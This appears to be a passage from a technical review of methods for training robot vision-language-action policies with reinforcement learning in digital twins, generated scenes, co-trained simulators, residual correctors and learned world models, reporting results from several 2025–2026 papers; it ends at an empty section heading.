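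A gripper would pass straight through these blobs, since they have no solid surface or weight. The twin therefore also needs a solid shape for each object, a simplified version of that shape for detecting collisions, and values for mass and friction. Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, had a vision-language model guess the mass and friction from the images. The alternative is to measure them by system identification, for which a set of Stanford course notes, *11. Sim2Real Robot Learning*, gives the formula

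$$e^* = \arg\min_e \sum_t \left| x^{\text{real}}_{t+1} - f_{\text{sim}}(x^{\text{real}}_t, u_t, e) \right|^2$$

Here $x^{\text{real}}_t$ is the recorded state at step $t$, $u_t$ is the command, and $f_{\text{sim}}$ is the simulator's prediction of the next state with physical parameters $e$. The best parameters bring the simulator's predictions closest to the recorded states.

Suppose the robot pushes a block and lets go when it is moving at half a metre per second. The block slides $v^2/(2\mu g)$, which is 2.5 centimetres if the friction coefficient $\mu$ is 0.5 and 4.2 centimetres if it is 0.3, so engineers can estimate the friction from the distance. They can't estimate the block's mass this way, because it doesn't appear in the formula. For that they would need to record something else, such as how fast the block speeds up under a known force. *D-REX* (2026) reports estimating the masses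 of various objects from pushes, with errors of 5% to 12%. In *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026), an AI agent works out which parameters a recording can determine, tries candidate values in the simulator and compares the resulting motion with the recording.

### The labour and the results

Building a twin used to take an expert days, but software now automates most of the process. SimFoundry needs one ordinary video and about five minutes of processing per object. An operator can spend another three minutes per object correcting the shapes, which raised their match score from 0.81–0.92 to 0.93–0.99 on a scale of 0 to 1. *AutoRSR* (2026) notes that people often still have to scan and separate the objects, repeat this when the workspace changes, and produce the first working robot movements.

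Ranawaka and colleagues trained π0.5 on simulated demonstrations from their twins, using imitation learning rather than RL, and ran it on a real arm with no real data for the task. It stacked dishes in every trial and put away a marker in 60%. In a broader test on 13 tasks in a cluttered scene, simulated demonstrations raised real-world success from 28% to about 45%. On seven tasks not in the training data, success hardly changed, from 26% to between 26% and 29%.

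Even a good copy of a scene can be too narrow to train on. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which policies trained on a single faithful twin succeeded in 25% of trials in the real scene, while policies trained on a set of "digital cousins" succeeded in 90%. A cousin has similar objects that work in the same way, such as a cabinet with a different handle, but doesn't match the original exactly. Training on a single twin can work less well because the twin has small errors that a policy can come to depend on. Cousins are a form of domain randomisation that varies whole objects. In Ranawaka and colleagues' tests, adding cousins raised the real-world success rate with unfamiliar pots by 50 percentage points.

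The training strategy can also affect how much of a policy's success in simulation carries over to the real robot. *SceneAgent* (2026) reports two policies trained only in reconstructed scenes to pick up and place objects. One succeeded in 57% of simulated trials and 22% of real ones. The other, trained with a different strategy, succeeded in 70% of simulated trials and 62% of real ones.

### Practising inside a twin

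In *TwinRL*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used digital twins for RL with Octo, a small open-source VLA. For each task, they filmed the workspace with a phone for one minute, ran reconstruction software for ten and spent three aligning the twin with the real robot. On a block-insertion task, a policy trained on 30 real demonstrations, all with the object in one part of the table, never succeeded in another part. After two hours of RL there on the real robot, it still wasn't succeeding consistently. Adding 30 demonstrations made in the twin to the original training data raised success in the new area to 62.5% before any RL on the real robot.

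Xu and colleagues then ran RL in the twin and continued it on the real robot, with a person stepping in to help. After about 20 minutes of robot time per task, success averaged 95% over four tasks. Training on the real robot was necessary partly because the twin doesn't calculate how objects respond to forces. It moves each object along with the gripper, so a simulated block can't slip or jam.

Xu and colleagues were surprised to find that adding failed rollouts from the twin slowed real-world training. Starting with 20 successful rollouts from the twin helped, and the policy reached 100% success after 3,500 training steps. When they added 40 failed rollouts, it had reached only 70% after 7,000 steps. They think the simulated failures were too random to resemble those on a real robot. The twin's lack of contact forces may be why, since without them it can teach a policy where to move but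 can't produce a realistic jam for the policy to learn from.

### Generating a hundred scenes

A digital twin prepares a policy for one place. Choi and colleagues argue that RL on real robots tends to narrow a VLA to a few scenes, so to keep theirs general they used software to generate 100 simulated scenes. Given an instruction such as "put the pen in the pen holder", the language model GPT-4o lists a background, the necessary objects and some distracting ones, and specifies which objects go on or in others. A 3D generator called EmbodiedGen then builds the scene, and GPT-4o checks it and discards it if it is physically implausible.

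Choi and colleagues started with π0, which had been trained on a large set of real recordings, and fine-tuned it with PPO for five days on eight GPUs. They used a variant of ReinFlow's added noise, rewarded only success, and randomised the lighting and the positions of the camera, robot and objects. RL trained the policy to generate an action chunk in one step instead of ten, making it more than twice as fast. With a single step, the policy can no longer choose between two different routes as flow matching allows, but this did no obvious harm on these tasks.

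In the generated scenes, success rose from 9.7% to 79.8%. Choi and colleagues then built 12 real scenes and ran both policies ten times in each. The original policy succeeded in 26 of its 120 trials (21.7%), and the RL policy in 90 (75%). The RL policy's successful attempts were also slightly faster, averaging 10.2 seconds compared with 11.5 for the original.

Most of the improvement came from better handling of objects, since movement errors fell much further than comprehension errors. The robot grasped and lifted the right object in 88% of trials, up from 45%. It still had trouble putting objects down. When told to place a blue teacup on a yellow one, the RL policy picked up the right cup in all ten trials but completed the task in only five. It also moved a screwdriver successfully in five of ten trials, though its RL training included no screwdriver. The original policy failed all ten.

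### Does variety explain the improvement?

Choi and colleagues trained policies on 1 to 50 scenes and tested each policy on 50 other scenes in simulation to see whether the number of training scenes mattered.

| Training scenes | Success in training scenes | Success in unseen scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 53.2% |
| 3 | 88.7% | 61.3% |
| 10 | 87.0% | 72.4% |
| 25 | 84.3% | 77.6% |
| 50 | 80.5% | 77.9% |

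The policy trained on one scene scored 41 points lower in unfamiliar scenes than in its training scene, while the gap for the policy trained on 50 scenes was less than three points. The benefit levelled off after about 25 scenes, but every policy was trained with the same amount of compute, so a policy with 50 scenes got half as much training in each as one with 25. More scenes might still help if training time increased too.

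The unseen scenes came from the same generator as the training scenes, which made the test easier. The improvement was smaller but still large with objects from two other sources, where the best policies reached about 63%, compared with about 42% after training on a single scene. A policy trained on three hand-built scenes reached 97% in those scenes but only 35% to 38% with the objects from other sources, so most of what it learned was specific to the three scenes.

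Only the policy trained on all 100 scenes ran on the real robot. Those trials are good evidence that the whole method works, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from the variety of scenes, from randomisation or from practice. Testing the policy trained on one scene on the real robot too would have helped to separate these effects.

Every task involved picking up one object and placing it on another. Choi and colleagues chose these tasks mainly because EmbodiedGen can't yet reliably generate many other kinds of object, such as drawers that open. More than 70% of π0's original training data was also picking and placing, so RL was improving a skill the policy already partly had.

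### The case for conventional simulators

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (November 2026), robotics researcher Kyle Vedder argued that robot learning will follow the path of language models. Language models first learned by imitating web text and then carefully chosen examples, but they still guessed confidently and compounded their own mistakes. RL made them more reliable because a model that couldn't recover from a wrong step scored worse. Vedder says most of the computing used to train language models now goes into RL.

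Vedder thinks robot models are still in the imitation stages, with far less data. Laboratories improve them using DAgger, in which people correct the policy in situations its own actions led to. He considers it untenable to do this for every new task until the robot is reliable. He has "a high degree of confidence" that the winning approach will be to build simulations from real scenes, train with RL in them and then return to the real robot. He uses "traditional simulator" to mean one whose physics comes from equations that engineers wrote, not from a network that has learned to predict video.

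His view has considerable merit because a conventional simulator makes it easy to run attempts, reset scenes and compute rewards. Choi and colleagues' results are consistent with it, and the falling cost of digital twins removes an old objection. The survey *Physical AI* also describes RialTo, an earlier system that used RL inside a replica of the real scene and improved success by 67% on average over other methods when objects moved or people disturbed the robot.

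But the comparison with language models is imperfect. A model learning mathematics or programming practises on the real task, since a proof that passes a proof checker in training is valid everywhere, whereas a robot in simulation practises on an approximation of, say, a drawer. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, notes that Figure trained a robot to walk with RL in simulation and that it then walked in reality without any changes, but that this approach works less well for many other tasks. Walking suits simulation because a manufacturer knows its own robot's weight and motors very well and most floors are hard and flat, but a household robot has to handle thousands of objects that nobody has measured.

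Some people expect hand-written physics to fail for that reason. The essay *learned sims* argues that conventional simulators will stop improving, as computer vision did before deep learning, and will have to learn from data. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes the company's plan to make its generative models match the physical world more closely, after it acquired the simulation company SceniX in July. Learned models can already build scenes for a conventional simulator, as they did for Choi and colleagues, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether equations or a network should predict what happens when things touch.

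### Tight fits and soft objects

Inserting a peg into a tight hole is a hard test for Vedder's view. Suppose the hole is 0.2 millimetres wider than the peg, and the digital twin places the hole a millimetre from its true position. Engineers can randomise the hole's position by a few millimetres so that the policy learns to look for it. But once the peg touches the rim, the result depends on friction, the exact shape of the edge and how far the arm bends, little of which the camera shows.

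Simulated practice has helped with such tasks but has not replaced real practice. When Xu and colleagues trained a robot to insert a hexagonal block, demonstrations from the twin raised real-world success from 27% to as much as 70%, and practice on the real robot provided the rest of the improvement. *TwinBridge* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used a twin with proper physics for five precise laboratory tasks and reached 98% success, but only after up to 25 minutes of real practice per task, with human help. If half an hour on the robot is enough, Vedder could be right that most practice will happen in simulation but wrong that simulation is sufficient.

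Soft objects are even harder to reconstruct. Six numbers are enough to describe a rigid box's position and orientation, but a towel modelled as a grid of 50 by 50 points needs 7,500, and the camera can't see the points inside a fold. The simulator also needs values for how the cloth stretches, bends and rubs against itself. SimFoundry handles rigid objects and ones with joints, such as drawers. *Support2Sim* (2026) handles only rigid objects, and rebuilds a scene from a single photograph in 6 to 19 minutes on average. Physical Intelligence used practice on real robots to train its RL policy for folding laundry.

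A digital twin can sometimes be useful without simulating physics. *Physical AI* describes Real2Render2Real, which copies an object's motion from a video of a person and renders a robot making the same movement, with collisions switched off. Policies trained to imitate these renderings did as well as policies trained on 150 real demonstrations. This doesn't work for RL, which requires simulating what happens when the robot does something different from the person in the video.

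Early work suggests that simulators can model some soft objects. *RoboSimStudio* (Chen, Xie and Yoo, 2026) starts with a phone video of a task, such as wiping a surface with a sponge. Coding agents build the simulation, using one physics program for the rigid parts and another for the sponge. An agent or a person then adjusts the contact model and the stiffness until the simulated sponge moves like the one in the video, and varies the stiffness around that value before training. As coding agents improve, this work will probably become easy enough to repeat for thousands of objects. However, it still requires a recording of each real object in use, and a sponge that was dry in the video will behave differently when it is wet.

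## Combining simulated practice with real data

A simulator that is too inaccurate to train a policy by itself can still be useful if real data corrects its errors. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes RL-Co, which trains a VLA with RL in a simulator while continuing to train it to imitate real demonstrations.

### How RL-Co works

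RL-Co starts with SFT on a mixture of simulated and real demonstrations:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \alpha\, L(\theta; D_{\text{sim}}) + (1-\alpha)\, L(\theta; D_{\text{real}})$$

Here $L$ is the error in copying a set of demonstrations, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the simulated ones. To teach π0.5 to open a drawer, Shi and colleagues recorded 20 real demonstrations and replayed them in the simulator. A program called MimicGen then adapted the movements to new starting positions until it had 1,000 successful simulated demonstrations. With $\alpha = 0.95$, 95% of the demonstrations drawn in training are simulated, but each real one is used about 2.6 times as often as each simulated one.

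In the second stage, the policy practises in the simulator, and training minimises

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{RL}} + \beta\, L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta; D_{\text{real}})$$

$L_{\text{RL}}$ is the PPO objective, negated so that lower is better. This term rewards the policy for recovering from its own mistakes, so the policy is not limited to what the demonstrations contain. The second term keeps the policy from forgetting how to act on real images.

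Suppose an update would make the network rely on the plain grey of the simulated drawer handle, lowering $L_{\text{RL}}$ by 0.03 but raising the error on the real demonstrations by 0.05. With $\beta = 1$, the total loss would rise by 0.02, so training would avoid the change. With $\beta = 0.1$, the total would fall by 0.025, so training would make it. Shi and colleagues used values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1, depending on the model and task.

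### Results on four tasks

The four tasks were putting an object in a bowl, pushing the cube of a named colour, opening a drawer and closing a drawer. Each had 20 to 50 real demonstrations. Building the simulator for all four took about one working day. Shi and colleagues aligned the simulated camera by hand and tuned the simulated arm until it followed one recorded movement to within about 2 centimetres. They left friction at its default value and didn't try to match textures or lighting.

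These are the success rates on the real robot:

| Policy | Training | Bowl | Push cube | Open drawer | Close drawer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Real demonstrations only | 6.3% | 20.0% | 0% | 10% | 9.1% |
| OpenVLA | Real and simulated demonstrations | 23.4% | 51.7% | 0% | 85% | 40.0% |
| OpenVLA | RL-Co | 57.8% | 68.3% | 35% | 95% | 64.0% |
| π0.5 | Real demonstrations only | 71.9% | 0% | 0% | 35% | 26.7% |
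| π0.5 | Real and simulated demonstrations | 68.8% | 10.0% | 10% | 95% | 45.9% |
| π0.5 | RL-Co | 81.3% | 18.3% | 65% | 100% | 66.1% |

Adding simulated demonstrations raised average success by 31 points for OpenVLA and 19 for π0.5. RL then added another 24 points for OpenVLA and 20 for π0.5. Even after RL, π0.5 rarely pushed the right cube. A policy that pushed one of the three cubes at random would succeed a third of the time, so π0.5 probably often failed to push any cube properly.

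Shi and colleagues tested only one trained checkpoint for each condition, in two sessions. That gave 64 trials for the bowl task, 60 for pushing and 20 for each drawer task. On the bowl task, RL raised π0.5 from 44 successes to 52, which could easily be chance. The rise from 2 successes to 13 at opening the drawer is too large to be chance, but a second training run might produce a better or worse policy. The paper's margins of error cover only the variation between the two sessions.

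RL-Co also reduced human work. On the drawer-opening task, it did better with 20 real demonstrations than SFT did with 200 and no simulation. Recording 200 demonstrations takes about two working days. RL-Co needs about a fifth of a day for its 20 demonstrations, plus a share of the day spent on the simulator and 11 hours of unattended computing.

The gain was smaller on a task that needed more precision, inserting a 20-millimetre square peg into a 22.5-millimetre hole. Success rose from 32.5% with mixed demonstrations to 42.5% with RL-Co. If each policy had 40 trials, that is four more successes.

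### What each ingredient contributes

Shi and colleagues tested the method with parts removed, using π0.5 on the bowl task. The full method succeeded 81.3% of the time. With no real data in either stage, success fell to 6.3%, so this simulator was far too inaccurate to train a policy on its own. Leaving the real demonstrations out of the RL stage lowered success substantially, and leaving them out of the first stage lowered it even more.

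The simulated demonstrations were just as necessary. When the first stage used only real demonstrations, the policy still failed almost every simulated attempt after more than three million RL steps. It presumably succeeded too rarely at the start for RL to have anything to reinforce. Skipping the first stage gave 0% success on the real robot, even though the policy still learned to copy both kinds of demonstration during RL.

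Another way to use a simulator is to train an expert there with RL, record its successes and have the VLA copy them alongside the real demonstrations. On the bowl task, this succeeded 75% of the time, close to RL-Co. On the drawer-opening task, it succeeded only 20% of the time, compared with 65% for RL-Co, although the two methods used about the same amount of simulated experience. A likely reason is that an expert's recordings don't show how to recover from the VLA's own mistakes.

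Shi and colleagues also checked whether the policy was just learning to exploit the simulator. They ran intermediate checkpoints for the bowl and drawer-opening tasks on the real robot, and real success generally rose with simulated success. The correlation was imperfect, but it is more relevant to RL than correlations based on policies that never trained in the simulator.

### Why varied textures were not enough

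Shi and colleagues tested whether more varied images could achieve the same result without the real demonstrations. They trained π0.5 for the bowl task in simulation alone, using 441 combinations of 21 table textures and 21 backgrounds. It succeeded in 10.9% of real trials. This is hard to distinguish from the 6.3% without real data or the extra variety, because the two sessions differed a lot, with 1 success in 32 trials and 6 in 32.

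The weak result fits Jin and colleagues' finding that varying table height and camera position helps more than varying textures or lighting. However, Shi and colleagues didn't vary geometry, so their experiment doesn't show that real data is better than domain randomisation in general. Without real data, Jin and colleagues' policies did much better when RL included all their variations, though on different tasks and a different robot.

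The importance of geometry also doesn't explain which part of the real data helps, because a real demonstration contains the true camera angle, textures and motor response all at once. New textures on real recordings didn't help either: when Shi and colleagues used a video model to make 1,000 restyled versions of the real demonstrations, the resulting policy succeeded 67% of the time, slightly less than the 72% from the original demonstrations alone.

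### Correcting a frozen VLA

If a VLA's weights never change, RL can't make it forget what it learned from real images. In FIND, Fang and colleagues kept π0.5 frozen and trained a small correction network, called a residual policy, on a real arm. Residual policies can also be trained in simulation.

In *Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement*, Kim, Saito and colleagues (2026) did this with GR00T N1.5, an earlier VLA in NVIDIA's GR00T series. They recorded 30 demonstrations per task on a real arm and replayed the same movements in a simulator. They fine-tuned one copy of the VLA on the real images and another on the simulated ones. Because both learned from the same movements, they tended to make the same mistakes, such as stopping just above a cube and closing the gripper on nothing. The corrector practised in simulation with the copy trained on simulated images,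 then worked on the real robot with the copy trained on real images, without further training.

At each step, the robot carries out

$$a_t = a_t^{\text{VLA}} + \pi_{\text{res}}(s_t)$$

where $a_t^{\text{VLA}}$ is the next action in the VLA's current chunk and $\pi_{\text{res}}(s_t)$ is the correction. (Rotations combine by multiplication instead.) The VLA takes about 140 milliseconds to produce a chunk of 16 actions, while the corrector takes less than one millisecond and runs at every step. It can therefore respond if a cup slips in the middle of a chunk.

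The corrector's input $s_t$ consists of the positions and orientations of the relevant objects, the gripper's position and whether it is open, and the VLA's proposed action, but no images. If a cube is 40 centimetres in front of the robot, the simulator and the real robot's tracking software both give a distance close to that, even though almost every pixel differs between the simulated image and the real one. The objects in the simulator can therefore be plain boxes and cylinders of the right size.

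The corrector raised success from 42 of 100 real trials to 76:

| Task | VLA alone | With corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 7 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Put a cube in a bowl | 9 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Stack two cubes | 7 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Close a drawer | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Stand a cup upright | 5 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

A corrector that used camera images succeeded in only 47 of 100 trials, despite training in a more realistic simulation with varied lighting and backgrounds. Kim and colleagues also trained a corrector on exact information from the simulator and then taught an image-based network to imitate it. The image-based network succeeded in 46 trials. Both image-based correctors were barely better than the VLA alone, which is good evidence that the images were the main obstacle on these tasks.

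The corrector also learned movements that nobody had demonstrated. It sometimes nudged a cube into a better orientation before grasping it, and it kept pressing on the drawer where the VLA alone would have lifted the gripper too early.

A corrector may add little to a VLA that is already good at a task. On the bowl task, π0.5 succeeded in 17 of 20 real trials both with and without a corrector, although Kim and colleagues report that a corrector improved π0.5 in another comparison.

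### When the object positions are wrong

The real robot estimates each object's position and orientation with a camera and a tracking program called FoundationPose. To prepare the corrector for small errors in these estimates, Kim and colleagues shifted the simulated positions by up to 5 millimetres and the orientations by up to about 6 degrees, with new errors at every step. In 10% of steps they replaced both values with zeros, so that the corrector learned to work without them. On the real robot, the corrector receives the same zeros whenever the tracker's confidence is low.

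The corrector succeeded in 76 of the 100 real trials when its training included both the small errors and the zeros. It succeeded in 69 without the small errors, 58 without the zeros, and 52 without either. Losing track of an object was apparently a bigger problem than a few millimetres of noise.

The zeros don't help when the tracker is confident but wrong. If the VLA is moving correctly towards a cube but the tracker places the cube 3 centimetres too far left, the corrector pushes the gripper left and can ruin an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. Kim and colleagues observed this failure when the estimated position drifted. In other trials, the tracker lost the cube when the closing gripper hid it, or followed a reflection on the table instead. The tracker's reported confidence stayed above the threshold in all these cases.

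This approach also requires someone to specify which objects matter, and each object needs a well-defined position and orientation, so it works much better for cubes and drawers than for towels. The simulator can still be wrong about friction or how much the gripper flexes, and the positions alone aren't enough to detect these errors.

### Using the VLA's own features

*VLaRL* (Saito, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same Microsoft group, removed the need for a tracker. Its corrector receives the features that the VLA has already computed from the images and the instruction, along with the proposed action, the gripper's position and the force on the robot's wrist. The VLA's features contain more information than object positions do, such as which of two cups the instruction refers to.

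But the simulated images produce different features from the real ones. VLaRL therefore trains another network, the mapper $M$, to make the simulated features resemble the real ones. A replayed demonstration doesn't line up with the original frame by frame, so training matches the two sets of features as a whole. The cost of pairing simulated frame $i$ with real frame $j$ is

$$C_{ij} = \frac{\lVert M(Z_i^{\text{sim}}) - Z_j^{\text{real}} \rVert^2}{n} + \lambda\,(\tau_i - \tau_j)^2$$

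where $Z$ holds the $n$ numbers that make up a frame's features, and $\tau$ is the fraction of the demonstration completed so far. Training looks for a low-cost way to pair up the frames and adjusts the mapper to lower the cost further. With $\lambda = 0.5$, pairing a frame from halfway through the task with one from 90% of the way through adds 0.08 to the cost, which discourages matching a grasp with a release. The corrector practises on mapped features in the simulator. On the real robot the features are already real, so it doesn't need the mapper.

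Saito and colleagues tested two VLAs, Flower and GR00T N1.7, on four tasks each, and the real-world success rate rose in all eight cases. With Flower, button pressing rose from 67.5% to 100% and block pushing from 22.5% to 50%. With GR00T N1.7, cup stacking rose from 17.5% to 45%. Each figure is based on 40 trials.

Without the mapper, the corrector made Flower worse at pushing the block. Flower alone succeeded in 22.5% of trials, but it failed in all 40 with a corrector trained on unmapped features. The corrector could change each action by at most a tenth of its normalised range, but small errors at every step were evidently enough to make the attempt fail. When Saito and colleagues instead removed the features from the corrector's inputs and kept the rest, success at pressing buttons and pushing blocks was about the same as with no corrector.

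The mapper works only with the VLA it was trained for, and each task still needs its own simulated copy and corrector. Saito and colleagues didn't compare the features directly with object positions, so it is unclear which works better when a tracker is available.

Each corrector trained for 60,000 simulated steps, which a real robot running at 10 steps per second could complete in under two hours. For a network this small, the main advantages of simulation are probably automatic resets, automatic rewards and harmless collisions, rather than the time saved.

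### Using simulation to guide practice on the robot

Correctors trained only in simulation can't learn how a real nail or table leg behaves. If the robot will practise on the real task anyway, simulation can make that practice much shorter. *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2025) keeps the critic from simulated training and uses it to reward progress on the real robot. The policies in the paper are not VLAs, but the idea doesn't depend on the type of policy.

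Let $V_{\text{sim}}(s)$ be the future reward that the critic predicts from state $s$. After each real step from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, the robot receives

$$\bar{r}_t = r_t + \gamma V_{\text{sim}}(s_{t+1}) - V_{\text{sim}}(s_t)$$

Suppose the robot is swinging a hammer towards a nail and hasn't yet earned any ordinary reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it receives about +0.05 if its next step raises the critic's prediction from 0.40 to 0.45, and about −0.05 if the prediction falls to 0.35. The robot gets feedback at every step instead of only at the end of an attempt.

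Training then looks only $H$ steps ahead. When we add up the new rewards, the intermediate predictions cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \bar{r}_t = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^H V_{\text{sim}}(s_H) - V_{\text{sim}}(s_0)$$

The starting value $V_{\text{sim}}(s_0)$ is fixed, so the robot has to find a few actions that earn reward or lead to a state with a high value under the critic. Yin and colleagues used $H = 1$ in one version and $H = 4$, or 0.8 seconds, in another. In simulation, the robot learned which states to aim for, so it only had to learn how to reach them on the real task.

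The critic's predictions don't have to be accurate for this to work, but it has to rank states sensibly. Yin and colleagues require that from every state, some real action satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma V_{\text{sim}}(s')\right] - V_{\text{sim}}(s) \ge -r(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. If the ordinary reward is zero, this means that the robot can always make progress by the critic's own measure. The condition can fail if the critic gives a high value to a table leg held at an angle that works in the simulator but jams in reality. A robot that looks only one step ahead could then get stuck there, because backing out would lower its reward.

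When the condition holds, even a very short horizon can produce a good policy. Yin and colleagues prove that if the critic's values are off by at most $\epsilon$ and the method doesn't use a learned model of the real dynamics, the performance loss is at most proportional to $\gamma^H \epsilon$. An earlier bound, which didn't assume the condition, was proportional to $\gamma^H \epsilon / (1-\gamma^H)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 1$, and ignoring constants, the bound falls from $99\epsilon$ to $0.99\epsilon$.

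Tests of simulation-guided fine-tuning covered hammering a nail, inserting a table leg, and pushing a puck, a towel and a soft ball. The simulator treated the towel and the ball as rigid pucks. Policies trained only in simulation did poorly on all five tasks, even with domain randomisation or simulators adjusted to real measurements. With simulation-guided fine-tuning, hammering and pushing reached 100% success within an hour of real-world practice, and insertion reached 70% within two hours. Ordinary RL that started from the same simulated training learned more slowly and often got worse at first.

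To calculate these rewards, the robot had to locate the objects, which it did using their colours or printed markers. Yin and colleagues also found that every method they tested took a long time to tune for the real robot.

Some of the same researchers later developed a version that works from camera images, described in *Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026). The robot learns four things in simulation: how to summarise an image, how much reward a state gives, how valuable the state is, and how actions change it. Training on the real robot updates only the last of these, how actions change the state, by comparing predicted changes with what actually happened. The robot then chooses actions by predicting the results of many possible sequences, each covering the next second in the arm's case.

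With 15 to 30 minutes of real data, this method typically scored about twice as high as any alternative on two assembly tasks and two walking tasks. On the assembly tasks, the alternatives included simulation-guided fine-tuning and a π0.5 model trained on 100 real demonstrations.

The simulated data had to include plenty of mistakes. In a simulated test of peg insertion, success fell from 90% to 10% when Levy and colleagues trained the networks only on an expert's attempts. Simulated failures were probably more useful to them than to Xu and colleagues, whose digital twin didn't simulate contact forces.

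Freezing the critic protects what it learned in simulation but can limit the final success rate, because the critic may stop distinguishing good real attempts from slightly better ones. Levy and colleagues suggest that near-perfect success may require updating the critic on real data as well, but when they tried this, the robot forgot much of what it had learned in simulation.

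## Practising inside a learned world model

Engineers can also replace hand-written physics with a world model, a network that learns from recordings to predict what a robot's cameras will see after given actions. Some world models rank finished policies very accurately, but training a policy in one is harder because the policy can learn through RL to exploit the model's errors.

### The loop and the data it needs

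Engineers usually start with a pretrained video generator and train it further on robot recordings, which pair camera images with the robot's actions. Practice then begins from a single real image, such as one of a banana next to a plate. The VLA outputs a chunk of actions, and the world model generates the next few frames. The VLA receives these as its new camera images and outputs another chunk, and so on until the time limit. A separate network estimates from the generated video whether the banana reached the plate. RL, usually GRPO, then updates the VLA, all without moving the real robot.

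The recordings used to train a world model have to include failures. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLAW* that world models trained mostly on demonstrations are too optimistic and miss small details of contact. The learned simulators of a four-legged robot, trained on recordings without any falls, were also too optimistic.

Guo and colleagues ran π0.5 on a real arm and trained the world model on its successes and failures. They then trained π0.5 to copy the successful real and generated rollouts. Success on tasks such as opening a book and scooping peanuts rose by 39.2 percentage points, and 11.6 of those points came from the generated rollouts.

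Engineers can also add random noise to the robot's actions while recording. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, tested whether this helps a small world model predict the effect of changing an action. If the true effect is $\Delta$ and the predicted effect is $\hat{\Delta}$, the error is

$$\frac{\lVert \hat{\Delta} - \Delta \rVert}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

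For example, if a nudge would really move a peg 4 millimetres and the model predicts 1 millimetre, the error is 0.75. In simulation, training on noisy demonstrations instead of clean ones reduced this error by about 16% on a pushing task and 48% on peg insertion. Both models predicted the results of the original actions about equally well, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the difference, which matters because RL works by comparing different actions.

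### VLA-RFT: rewarding similarity to an expert

Li, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *VLA-RFT*, avoid having to detect success. Their reward measures how closely the generated video matches an expert's attempt.

Their world model has only 138 million parameters and works like a language model, converting images and actions into tokens and predicting the tokens of the next image. Starting from an image in a demonstration, the policy proposes 16 action chunks, and the world model generates a short video for each. The reward is

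$$R = -\sum_{t}\left[\lambda_1\, L_1(\hat{o}_t, o_t) + \lambda_2\, \mathrm{LPIPS}(\hat{o}_t, o_t)\right]$$

Here $\hat{o}_t$ is a generated frame and $o_t$ is the matching frame from the expert's attempt. $L_1$ compares the two pixel by pixel. LPIPS compares features that a vision network extracts from them, which better matches how similar they look to a person. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the two terms.

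Li, Ding and colleagues got the best results when they also ran the expert's actions through the world model and used that video as the reference. This raised average success on LIBERO by 4.5 points, from 86.6% to 91.1%, after 400 steps of GRPO. Using the recorded frames as the reference helped less, probably because the world model blurs the gripper, which then doesn't match the sharp recorded frame even if the action was right. Comparing the actions directly, with no world model, added only 1.1 points.

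The videos are short, so errors have little time to build up. But the policy loses reward for doing the task differently from the expert, and it starts only from situations in the demonstrations, so it gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. When Li, Ding and colleagues moved the objects by up to 5 centimetres, this training raised success only from 48% to 52.5%. They tested only in simulation.

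### WoVR: practising whole tasks

In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reward success instead, which lets the policy find its own way of doing the task. They modified Wan 2.2, a video generator with five billion parameters, to take robot actions as input. Like π0, Wan 2.2 uses flow matching, but it turns noise into video frames instead of actions.

For each new chunk of video, the world model receives the first frame of the rollout and the four most recent ones. Without the first frame, objects drifted or disappeared in long rollouts. Jiang and colleagues add a little noise to the recent frames during training, because during rollouts those frames are the model's own imperfect output.

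A small image classifier checks the generated frames for success and gives a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO then updates the policy, ignoring everything after the first success in each rollout. A larger vision-language model that scored partial progress made the policy learn faster at first, but the final success rate was similar and generating rollouts took about three times as long.

WoVR tries to limit prediction errors in two ways. Some rollouts start from recorded images close to the point where the original policy tends to fail, so the world model doesn't have to generate the earlier steps. Partway through training, engineers can run the improved policy on the real task and use the new recordings to update the world model.

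One test used LIBERO in place of the real world, with a limit of 2,500 rollouts for each group of ten tasks. WoVR raised average success from 40.5% to 69.5%, while GRPO trained directly on the same number of rollouts reached 44.6%. SimpleVLA-RL reached 96.9% by practising in LIBERO with far more rollouts, so a world model is most useful when real attempts are scarce.

Jiang and colleagues then tested two real arms, a precise Franka and a cheaper, less accurate Piper, with 30 trials per task:

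| Arm | Policy | Task | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka | OpenVLA-OFT | Banana onto plate | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Franka | OpenVLA-OFT | Bread into toaster | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| Franka | OpenVLA-OFT | Open drawer | 46.7% | 63.3% |
| Piper | OpenVLA-OFT | Average of three tasks | 15.5% | 28.9% |
| Piper | π0.5 | Average of the same three | 34.4% | 56.7% |

The improvement on the banana task is far too large to be due to chance. On the Piper, towel-folding successes rose only from 3 to 6 with OpenVLA-OFT and from 6 to 9 with π0.5, and these gains could easily be due to chance.

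The world models needed 120 to 210 real rollouts per task, which would take roughly one and a half to three hours at the pace of Fang and colleagues' experiment. To make the rollouts more varied, Jiang and colleagues ran versions of the policy saved at different points during SFT. They didn't update the world model during RL on the real tasks, because collecting more data would have taken too long, so they tested that part of the method only on LIBERO.

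### One world model for many tasks

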